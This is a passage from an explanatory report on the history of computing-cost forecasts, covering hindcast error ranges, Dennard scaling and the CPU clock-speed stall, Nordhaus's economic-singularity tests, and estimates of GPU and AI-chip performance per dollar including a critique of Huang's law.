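The test makes the method look better than it should because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known which ones to drop. This matters less for chips, whose costs had been falling fast for decades.

### From errors in cost to a range of dates

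Farmer and Lafond have no series for the price of computing speed, but they do have one for transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. It covers 38 years and so contains 37 yearly changes. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2000 expects this trend to reach some target in 25 years. At a drift of −0.50 the cost halves about every 17 months, so the target is 18 halvings away, a fall of about 270,000 times. The typical error follows in four steps:

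1. τ + τ²/m = 25 + 625/37 = 41.9.
2. Multiplying by 36/34 gives 44.4, whose square root is 6.66.
3. Multiplying by the volatility, 0.24, gives 1.60. This is an error in the logarithm of cost, so the cost itself is typically wrong by a factor of about five.
4. Cost falls by 0.50 a year on this scale, so an error of 1.60 is worth about 3.2 years.

Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the error from 1.60 to 2.18, which is equivalent to a factor of nine in cost or 4.4 years. The range of dates also extends further on the late side, because errors have longer to build up if the target is reached late. The table applies the same method to DRAM, the main type of memory chip, which has a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. The dates in the table are the years when the forecast cost, plus or minus one or two typical errors, reaches the target.

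| Forecast made in 2000 for 2025 | Typical error in cost | Two chances in three | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, independent shocks | 5 times | 2022–2029 | 2020–2033 |
| Transistors, shocks in runs | 9 times | 2021–2030 | 2018–2036 |
| Memory chips, shocks in runs | 32 times | 2019–2035 | 2014–2052 |

Predicting a single year, such as 2029 or 2045, therefore implies far more precision than a trend in chip prices can give. Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain are at least as uncertain. At the transistor trend's rate of growth, a tenfold change in that requirement moves the predicted date by 4.6 years, about the same as a typical error over 25 years. The estimates that Moravec and Sandberg exchanged in 1998 differed by much more than a factor of ten.

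The ranges also assume that the drift stays constant, but it changed in Nordhaus's series. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the average rate of the previous forty years would have expected costs to fall about 1,400-fold by 2005. Nordhaus estimates that they fell about 700,000-fold, so 37 years of expected progress took 20. The error is 6.2 on the logarithmic scale, whereas the formula, with the transistor volatility and runs of shocks, gives a typical error of 1.8. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that across 53 technologies the breaks are not large or common enough to make the method unreliable. For any one technology, a break can still be the largest source of forecast error.

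### Time or production

In the general form that these researchers use, Moore's law treats cost as a function of time. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship in 1936, after studying aircraft manufacture. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws in hindcasts on 51 technologies.

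Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. It also had an advantage because the researchers gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

The two laws agree because cumulative production usually grows exponentially at a steady rate. If cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and those doublings come at regular intervals, then cost also falls by a fixed percentage per year. For transistors, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582 a year, and each unit of that rise lowered the logarithm of cost by 0.849. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.494 a year, close to the measured 0.498. The cost of a transistor fell by about 44% with each doubling of cumulative production.

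The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more for forecasts of the 2040s than the hindcasts suggest. Cumulative transistor production was doubling about every 14 months. If that growth rate halved, Wright's law would predict that transistors get cheaper half as fast, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate. Whether production causes the fall in cost is uncertain, because cheaper chips also sell in larger numbers. Lafond and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

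### Looking for the singularity in the economy

Nordhaus returned to the subject with a different test. If computing were about to transform society, he reasoned, signs of it should already be visible in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He updated his cost series to 2012 and found an average fall of 53% a year since 1940, though he allowed that chips might have slowed over the last decade. (Later researchers studied that slowdown in detail.)

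Cheap computing alone does not make an economy grow quickly, because people also need food, houses and care. Its effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods and services, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, buyers spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy then becomes the largest, and overall growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below one, that share shrinks, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth.

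Nordhaus simulated the first case with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25, and 10% annual growth in the productivity of information capital (computers, software and the like). Growth looked ordinary for decades, then accelerated sharply after about 70 years. Almost all income went to the owners of capital, yet wages were rising 200% a year by year 80.

He then derived seven signs of an approaching singularity and looked for each in US data.

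| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly the other way, 1929–2012 | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Average of 1.3% a year, 1949–2014, drifting down | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, ever faster | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
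| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly slower | No |
| Information takes a rising share of all capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Nordhaus extended the trends for the two signs he did find until each share reached 80%, roughly where growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information's share of capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was at least about 100 years away.

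The second of these signs is weaker than it looks, because most of the rise in information's share came before 1990, when it had already reached 9.1%. Computers fell from 0.7% of all capital in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, although calculations kept getting much cheaper. Businesses were getting far more computing while spending a smaller part of their capital on it, which is what happens when information is a poor substitute for other things.

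Straight-line extrapolation is poorly suited to dating a process that accelerates. In Nordhaus's own simulation, a rising capital share speeds up growth, which raises the share further, so a line drawn through the early years would put the takeoff too late. A reader on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, compared the problem to a pond in which the lilies double every year. When they cover 1% of the pond, many models fit the data, and about seven years later the pond is full.

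The same reader objected that Nordhaus quotes a figure for the brain's computing power, 10^18 operations per second, and a steady fall in the cost of computing, but never combines them. The reader did so roughly, assuming that each 10^18 operations per second adds $1,000 a year to the world's output and that the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. If 10^18 operations per second costs $1,000 in 20 years, output rises by $1 trillion a year. If the price falls to $1 ten years later, output rises by $1 quadrillion a year, and growth passes 20% a year in less than 30 years.

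Another reader replied that each extra calculation might be worth less as the supply grows. This is Nordhaus's question about substitution, and the first reader's model assumes an answer by valuing the billionth artificial brain as highly as the first. Nordhaus's tests measure how buyers have behaved so far, but the machines they bought could not yet replace most human work. He called his conclusion tentative and suggested that others rerun the tests as new figures came in.

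## 2004 to 2022: conventional processors fall behind the trend

When Nordhaus updated his cost series in 2015, he acknowledged that progress in chips might have slowed over the previous decade. He was right about central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary computers. Their clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, and the CPU performance a dollar could buy then grew more and more slowly, although transistor counts kept growing. Engineers could no longer shrink transistors and speed them up without making the chip hotter.

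### Dennard scaling and why it failed

A transistor gives off a little heat every time it switches, and a chip can shed only so much heat from each square centimetre. As The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt unless each one gave off less heat. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues had worked out how to achieve this. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, gave rules for shrinking a transistor, now known as Dennard scaling. For one generation of chips they work like this:

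1. Engineers shrink the transistor's length, width and insulating layers to 0.7 of their old size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, twice as many transistors fit on the same area.
2. They lower the operating voltage to 0.7 as well. The electric field inside the transistor stays as strong as before, so it behaves in the same way.
3. The smaller transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
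4. Switching power is proportional to capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt) × voltage² × clock speed. That makes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half the old power.
5. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat per area as before.

The voltage matters most because the formula squares it. The table shows what happens over one generation if engineers can no longer lower it.

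| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | 1 times | 0.7 times |
| Transistors per area | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Heat per area | 1 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |

By the early 2000s, the operating voltage was close to its minimum. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode passes a threshold, and a lower operating voltage needs a lower threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and the leaking current grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Dennard's rules did not account for this leakage, which hardly mattered in the chips of the 1970s. By 2004 it made up a large part of a processor's power use. According to the chip designer Rambus, neither the operating voltage nor the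 threshold can fall much further, so designers can no longer hold power constant and also get all the extra speed that smaller transistors offer.

Processor clock speeds levelled off between 3 and 4 GHz (billions of steps per second). The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason. Chips' power use had grown exponentially for years, to the point where further increases made little economic sense. The fastest processor in the Council's data ran at 4.7 GHz and still looked like an exception in 2011.

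### The clock speeds the industry expected

At a chip conference in February 2001, Intel's architecture chief, Pat Gelsinger, warned that without new designs, processors would match the heat of a nuclear reactor within ten years and that of the sun's surface by 2015, as The Register reported in *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). In the paper behind the talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Gelsinger estimated that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, with a factor of 13 from better manufacturing and 4 from better design. Features shrank from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres over the same decade. Under Dennard's rules, that shrinkage allows clocks only about 5.6 times as fast without extra heat, so in the 1990s clock speeds were already rising faster than the rules allowed.

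Yet the same paper ends by predicting that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second. Gelsinger had reason to be bold. In 1989 he and his colleagues had forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz and 750 MIPS, which badly underestimated its clock speed and performance. Warnings in the mid-1970s and in 1996 that Moore's law was about to end had also proved wrong. In an on-stage conversation that Intel (2007) transcribed, Gelsinger reminded Moore that he had predicted the law's end many years earlier, and Moore agreed. After a decade of beating cautious forecasts, Intel had learned to discount them, though the forecasts it had beaten were about different limits.

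The industry as a whole made the same mistake. Chipmakers and their suppliers jointly drew up the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which projected the technology 15 years ahead. Design & Reuse (2001) gives the clock speeds projected in the 1999 edition, Kahng (2002) gives those from the 2001 edition, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) gives a third set.

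| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.9 GHz | 3.1 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2004 | 3.5 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 4.2 GHz |
| 2005 | 4.2 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 5.2 GHz |

Forecasts of clock speeds for 2004 and 2005 rose as the stall approached. In the 2001 edition, the engineers predicted 6.7 GHz for 2007. In the 2003 edition, they raised that to 9.3 GHz and predicted 15 GHz for 2010 and 53 GHz for 2018. The 2018 figure was more than ten times what ordinary processors reached.

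The 2003 roadmap's figures were incompatible with Dennard scaling from the start. Between 2003 and 2018, the smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 100 to 18 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Under Dennard's rules, the voltage would fall from 1.2 volts to about 0.2, but the roadmap lowered it only to 0.7. According to the power formula, each transistor built to the roadmap's 2018 figures would use about 1.1 times as much power as one from 2003, and 31 times as many would fit in the same area. Heat from that area would rise about 34-fold, while the roadmap allowed a chip of constant size only to double its power, from 149 to 300 watts.

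This estimate assumes that the same share of transistors switches in every clock cycle. Designers can fill the extra space with memory, which switches less often, and Gelsinger estimated that memory uses about a tenth as much power as logic. But even if every added transistor were used for memory, heat would rise more than fourfold.

The roadmap's numbers were partly goals, which could be ambitious without anyone knowing how to reach them. According to ITRS, companies often treated them as targets to beat ahead of schedule. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that as late as July 2005, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the next edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of shrinking. The engineers did not cut the clock forecast until 2007, when they lowered it to 4.7 GHz for that year, with growth of about 8% a year afterward. At that rate, clock speeds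 would have reached 11 GHz in 2018, a fifth of the earlier figure but still more than twice what processors reached.

### Several processors on one chip

Gelsinger had already proposed the solution that designers adopted, which was to put multiple complete processors (cores) on one chip. Intel's Fred Pollack had observed that, on the same manufacturing process, a new processor design took up twice the area of the old one but gave only about 1.4 times the performance, so performance grew only with the square root of the area. Using the same area for two cores would give nearly twice the performance on work that divides easily, such as handling many separate transactions.

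The end of Dennard scaling slowed the growth of single-core performance. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) splits the performance gain of each chip generation before 2000 into a factor of 1.4 from faster clocks and a factor of 1.41 from Pollack's rule, which multiply to 1.97, almost a doubling. Without faster clocks, a single core becomes 1.41 times as fast each generation and needs two generations to double its speed.

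Even programs that can divide their work among cores speed up by less than the number of cores. If a tenth of a program's work has to run one step after another, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Forecasts of a chip's total operations were therefore safer than forecasts that existing programs would keep speeding up.

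### Transistor counts and the wait between generations

Transistor counts kept up with Gelsinger's forecasts better than clock speeds did. eWeek's *Intel Looks to 1 Billion-Transistor Chip* reported that Intel expected its first processor with a billion transistors in 2007. In 2009, Intel presented an eight-core server chip with 2.3 billion, more than double what Gelsinger had expected for 2010. His forecast of a trillion operations per second was also met on time, but by graphics cards.

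Transistor counts doubled about every 19 months between the Pentium 4, which had 42 million in 2000, and the eight-core chip. That rate overstates the improvement in manufacturing, because a large server processor is a bigger chip than a desktop one, with much more memory on it. Zhang points out that some later products also reach high counts by putting several chips in one package. He prefers to measure transistors per unit of area and finds that the doubling time for this density had lengthened to more than three years by 2022.

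Zhang also proposes a replacement for Moore's law, in which the logarithm of transistor density grows in proportion to *x* ÷ ln(*x*), where *x* is the number of years since 1943. Growth slows but never stops, and it slows too little to match the slowdown he describes. The doubling time lengthens by only about a sixth between 1975 and 2022, for example from 2 years to 2.3. The starting year of 1943 has no physical meaning, and Zhang notes that its match with the start of work on the early computer ENIAC is a coincidence.

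The wait between manufacturing generations lengthened too. Each generation, or node, shrinks features to about 0.7 of their previous size. Memory makers went through three steps between 1995 and 2002, a little over two years each, and the 2003 roadmap projected a step every three years from then on. InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’* reported that Moore expected two to three years per generation, which would make 30-nanometre processors available by 2010. He thought the direction below that size was unclear, and said "there is always some type of catastrophe in the future".

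Intel at first kept to the faster pace, with 32-nanometre processors in 2010, 22-nanometre ones in 2012 and 14-nanometre ones in 2014, but its 10-nanometre generation did not arrive in quantity until 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, took the lead. It began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025. The latest generation took three years to arrive, and it fits only about 15% more transistors into an area than the preceding version of the 3-nanometre process.

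Node names no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip. In 2003 the roadmap's engineers complained that companies were advertising "90-nanometre" chips whose wiring measured 110 to 120 nanometres by the roadmap's definition. The companies had apparently averaged the wiring measurement with the transistor's much shorter gate length. Anyone who calculates a doubling time from node names will therefore overestimate progress.

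In 2016 the industry ended the international roadmap in its old form. The roadmap had set a common timetable for shrinking features, which suited an industry in which many companies took the same step at about the same time. The engineers' association IEEE runs the successor, which covers whole systems as well as transistors (*International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, 2020).

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

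For a forecast based on price, the cost of each transistor matters more than the number on a chip. Chipmakers had lowered the cost per function (one transistor or one bit of memory) by 25 to 30% a year, and the roadmap's fixed target was 29%. The engineers calculated that figure by assuming that a chip at a constant price would hold twice as many functions every two years.

The 2003 edition is also inconsistent here. It expects processors of constant size to double their transistors once per three-year generation. At a constant price, cost per transistor would then fall 21% a year. To reach the required 29%, manufacturers would have to make the silicon itself about 11% cheaper every year. By Mack's figures, silicon was instead getting about 10% more expensive every year, so cost per transistor fell more slowly than the roadmap required.

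Analysts and chipmakers disagree about whether the cost per transistor kept falling after the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011. Some industry analysts calculated that transistors were cheapest at 28 nanometres and cost more in the next generations, because factories had to print the finest patterns in several passes. Intel maintained that its own transistors kept getting cheaper. Both could be right, because the cost per transistor depends on how much each company increased its density and how much more each wafer cost, and companies rarely publish their wafer costs.

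If density doubles every two years, the cost of an area of silicon can rise by up to 41% a year before transistors become more expensive. If it doubles every three years, the limit is 26%. At that slower pace, with Mack's 10% annual rise in silicon cost, cost per transistor would still fall about 13% a year and halve in five years, compared with two years under the roadmap's target. The 2-nanometre generation increases density by only 15%, so each transistor becomes more expensive if the cost of a processed wafer rises by more than 15%.

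### What a dollar of computing bought

AI Impacts, the research project that had examined Kurzweil's argument for 2045, compared four sets of data to check whether price-performance was still on its old course. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) concludes that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or 78% a year. The agreement among the sets is weaker evidence than four independent sources would be, because two of them draw on Moravec's list of machines and AI Impacts itself called a third, from Wikipedia, dubious. Only two sets had any data after 2002, and one of those, which seemed to cover only CPUs, showed a sharp slowdown in its last few years.

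For the recent past, AI Impacts (2017) looked at GPUs, because these had become the cheapest source of computing. Its two measurements are therefore not evidence about CPUs:

- **Peak speed.** The group collected peak single-precision (32-bit) speeds and launch prices of chips from several Wikipedia pages. Computing per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years.
- **Measured speed.** It used archived price lists from PassMark, a company that publishes speed tests. To avoid errors in the data, it took the chips near the top of each list instead of the very best. Computing per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, which makes a tenfold gain in about 12.

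Neither series slowed further between 2011 and 2017. Six years at the old rate would have brought a gain of about 32 times, compared with 2.4 to 4 times at the new rates.

Katja Grace put the new pace at "more like twelve years" per factor of ten and called the investigation "cursed". Grace (2017) found conflicting figures everywhere and warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress over so short a period. Noise of that size could not explain the whole shortfall from the old trend, which is about a full order of magnitude. A bigger worry is that the old rate comes mainly from instructions per second on CPUs, while the new one comes mainly from arithmetic or graphics tests on GPUs. Grace noticed that some recent prices were far lower than the old trend predicted and others were higher, which suggests that the conversions between measures were poor.

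The Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton avoided much of this problem by following one kind of chip with one family of tests. Their *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with the SPEC benchmarks, sets of real programs such as compilers, video compression and weather models. Each version of SPEC gives separate results for integer (whole-number) and floating-point arithmetic, and for speed (the time to finish one task) and rate (the number of tasks finished in a given time). Extra cores raise the rate results.

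SPEC changed its test programs in 2006 and 2017, so the two economists linked the versions through computers that had run both. One Cisco server scored 83 on the older integer speed test and 9.86 on the newer one, and they rescaled every newer score by that ratio. They took prices from PassMark's archived lists and two hobbyist databases, TechPowerUp and CPU-World, averaged them where the sources disagreed, and adjusted for inflation. Then they fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, allowing its slope to change in 2005 and 2015.

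Their results are base-10 logarithmic rates printed with a percent sign, so the table converts them to ordinary yearly growth in computing per dollar. The average falls in cost of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 "per cent" a year are in hundredths of an order of magnitude. At the first rate, cost halved every 18 or 19 months, whereas an ordinary fall of 19.5 per cent a year would have halved it every 3.2 years.

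| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating-point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 3% |

The average doubling time rose from about a year and a half to more than three years, and then to 21 years. Much of the last figure comes from one test, the floating-point speed score, which shows computing becoming more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work raised the price of chips that are good at this arithmetic, and that pandemic shortages may have raised it further. Without that test, average growth from 2015 to 2022 is 9% a year, a doubling in nearly eight years. This is probably a fairer summary of ordinary processors, though still far below the old rate.

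The sample has other weaknesses. SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers rather than home computers or phones. For machines with several processors, the economists multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which probably overstates the cost. The prices cover only processors, while Nordhaus priced whole computers, so the new series does not continue his exactly. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a slowdown that appears in all four tests.

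Computing per dollar rose, on average, by a total of a little under 100-fold from 2000 to 2022. If it had kept growing at its 2000 to 2005 rate, it would have risen about 19,000-fold. By 2022, ordinary processors were about 12 years behind the trend that forecasters could see at the start of the century.

The economists date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and "not earlier", which matters to their argument because productivity growth in many rich countries had weakened about ten years before. Their own table does not support that date. Growth in computing per dollar fell by more than half after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended, and the fall is statistically significant in three of the four tests. It also appears in all three of their combined indexes, even though these give a growing share to GPUs, whose computing per dollar still grew about 21% a year after 2015.

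## 2006 to 2026: graphics processors and AI chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) escaped much of this slowdown. They began as helper chips that worked out the colour of each point on a screen, doing the same simple sum for millions of points at once. In 2006 the American company Nvidia released a GPU design whose processing units could also do general arithmetic, and over the next decade scientists and AI researchers adopted it. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), and a GPU can do those multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are now by far the most widely used chips for AI.

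### Why GPUs kept getting faster

CPU designers had relied on rising clock speeds to run one stream of instructions faster. GPU designers divide the chip into thousands of simple units that carry out the same instruction on different data. Each manufacturing generation makes room for more units, so the chip gets faster even if the clock does not. Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up ordinary programs, but it matters little for matrix multiplication because nearly all the work can be done in parallel.

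More units explain only part of the gain. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace the rest across 102 Nvidia models. Lower precision made a large contribution. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs smaller circuits, so a chip usually does twice as many operations a second when the bits per number are halved. AI programs tolerate the extra rounding errors well. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its hardware in 2016 and 4-bit arithmetic in 2024.

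In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. Each original Tensor Core could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third in a single clock step. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, while an ordinary GPU core does one of each per step. Together, 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Since 2020 Tensor Cores have also been able to skip zeros, which doubles peak speed if at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, but many programs have no such data.

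The chips also grew, until they were about as large as the area that a printing machine can expose in one step. Nvidia's 2024 design, Blackwell, gets past this limit by joining two chips so that they work as one. Moore's 1965 objection that bigger chips are more likely to contain a defect still applies, so Nvidia includes spare cores. Faulty cores can then be switched off and the chip can still be sold. The full design of Nvidia's 2022 chip has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the products on sale have 16,896 or 14,592.

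All this takes power. Nvidia's best GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. The 64-bit speed of its top models, which matters for some scientific work, peaked in 2022 and then fell as Nvidia used the chip space for low-precision arithmetic instead.

Several of these gains will be hard to repeat. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. This is one reason Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that speeds will keep rising at the rates they measured.

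### Speed per dollar, measured three ways

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, produced a widely used estimate that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% range of 2.24 to 2.72. The group combined two existing data sets into a sample of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, many of them cards for home computers. It divided each GPU's peak 32-bit speed by its price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

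Epoch AI also fitted trends to two smaller groups of GPUs. The GPUs that offered the best value in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. The 26 models that researchers had used to train notable machine-learning systems improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. But the estimate for those 26 models ranged from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so they may not have differed from the rest. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

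Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The chips' 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so some of the gain went to Nvidia, and 16-bit speed per dollar grew about 41% a year, doubling every two years. Adjusting the prices for inflation of about 2.5% a year would bring that growth closer to 44%.

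Prices are the weakest part of this data. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar calculation because they found no reliable price for them.

Both studies count each model once, however many units the company sold. Epoch AI's newer series, published in 2026, weights chips by sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, and doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave this figure on 5 November 2026. It also showed the total computing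 power of the chips sold growing 2.5-fold a year, with more than half of that growth coming from higher spending.

| Chips counted | Speed counted | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| The best value in each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
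| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, skipping zeros | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

The fitted rate of 49% a year reflects a jump more than a steady trend. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year. A chip's performance per dollar changes little once it is on sale, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch to a new model. Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 72% of spending in the first quarter of 2024, and its Blackwell models GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% in the last quarter of 2025. Between the first and last quarters of the data, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, which is less than the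 fitted rate.

### Why the answers differ

The studies' estimates of growth in 32-bit speed per dollar are close. Epoch AI's 2022 sample gives 33% a year and the MIT sample 31%, and Del Sozzo and colleagues quote 30% from a later Epoch AI data set. Estimates of growth in speed alone differ far more, at 28% a year in the later Epoch AI data set and 51% in the MIT sample. The MIT sample consists of expensive chips whose prices rose along with their speed, so much of the difference disappears when speed is divided by price.

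The gap is larger at 16 bits, 41% against 30%, mostly because the two groups treat Tensor Cores differently. Epoch AI put them on a separate trend from ordinary cores, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues put both on one trend because they compete for space on the chip. For GPUs from before 2016, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed, since those chips did 16-bit work no faster. Their line therefore starts with ordinary cores at 32 bits and ends with Tensor Cores at 16. This is a fair account of what AI developers gained over those years, but the yearly rate includes two one-time changes, the switch to 16 bits and the switch to Tensor Cores.

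A series based on 32-bit peak speed, by contrast, understates how much computing power most developers get for their money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit peak speed, and notes that modern AI training mostly runs at lower precision.

Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch AI's 2026 series values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centres, so the series uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would pay more for the TPU, so the gap would be smaller. The effect on the average is modest, since the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance in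 the last quarter of 2025.

These figures all exclude electricity, buildings and the rest of the server. They also use peak performance, which for Nvidia's chips assumes a boosted clock speed that a GPU can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

### Huang's law

Much higher rates circulate under the name Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In its early form it held that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, doubling about every 13 months. In 2024 Huang presented a steeper version, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. It compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it mixes precisions, and the numbers they give make it possible to take the claim apart:

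1. Dividing 20,000 by 19 gives about 1,050. That is ten doublings in eight years, or one every 0.8 years.
2. The 2016 figure counts 16-bit operations and the 2024 figure counts 4-bit ones. Two halvings of the bits account for a factor of about 4.
3. The 2024 figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros, which accounts for another factor of 2.
4. The remaining gain is about 130-fold. That is seven doublings, or one every 1.14 years.

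Even the corrected rate is faster than the doubling every 1.43 years that the MIT team found across all 102 GPUs. Huang's comparison uses only the best chip of each generation, and it starts with the last generation before Tensor Cores, so it includes the full gain from introducing them. It also leaves out price. A forecaster who applied the 0.8-year doubling time to price-performance would expect a thousandfold gain in eight years, but at 41% a year that gain would take 20 years.

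Epoch AI makes a more careful comparison between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 36.) The 37-fold increase is a little over five doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. The annual growth rate is 49%, the same as in the spending-weighted series.

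To avoid Huang's problem, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes the effect of precision as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, which is not the case on the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, which has the same type of GPU as the GB300, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones, about three times as many.

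| Score used for the 2025 chip | Operations × bits, in trillions per second | Gain over the P100 (304) | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 56,000 | 184 times | 33 times | 1.8 years |
| 8-bit | 36,000 | 118 times | 21 times | 2.0 years |

Only the 4-bit score comes near Epoch AI's factor of 200, so the group seems to have used that score. A developer whose program runs well on 4-bit numbers gets the full gain, but for everyone else the chip is about 21 times better value than the P100, which is growth of close to 40% a year.

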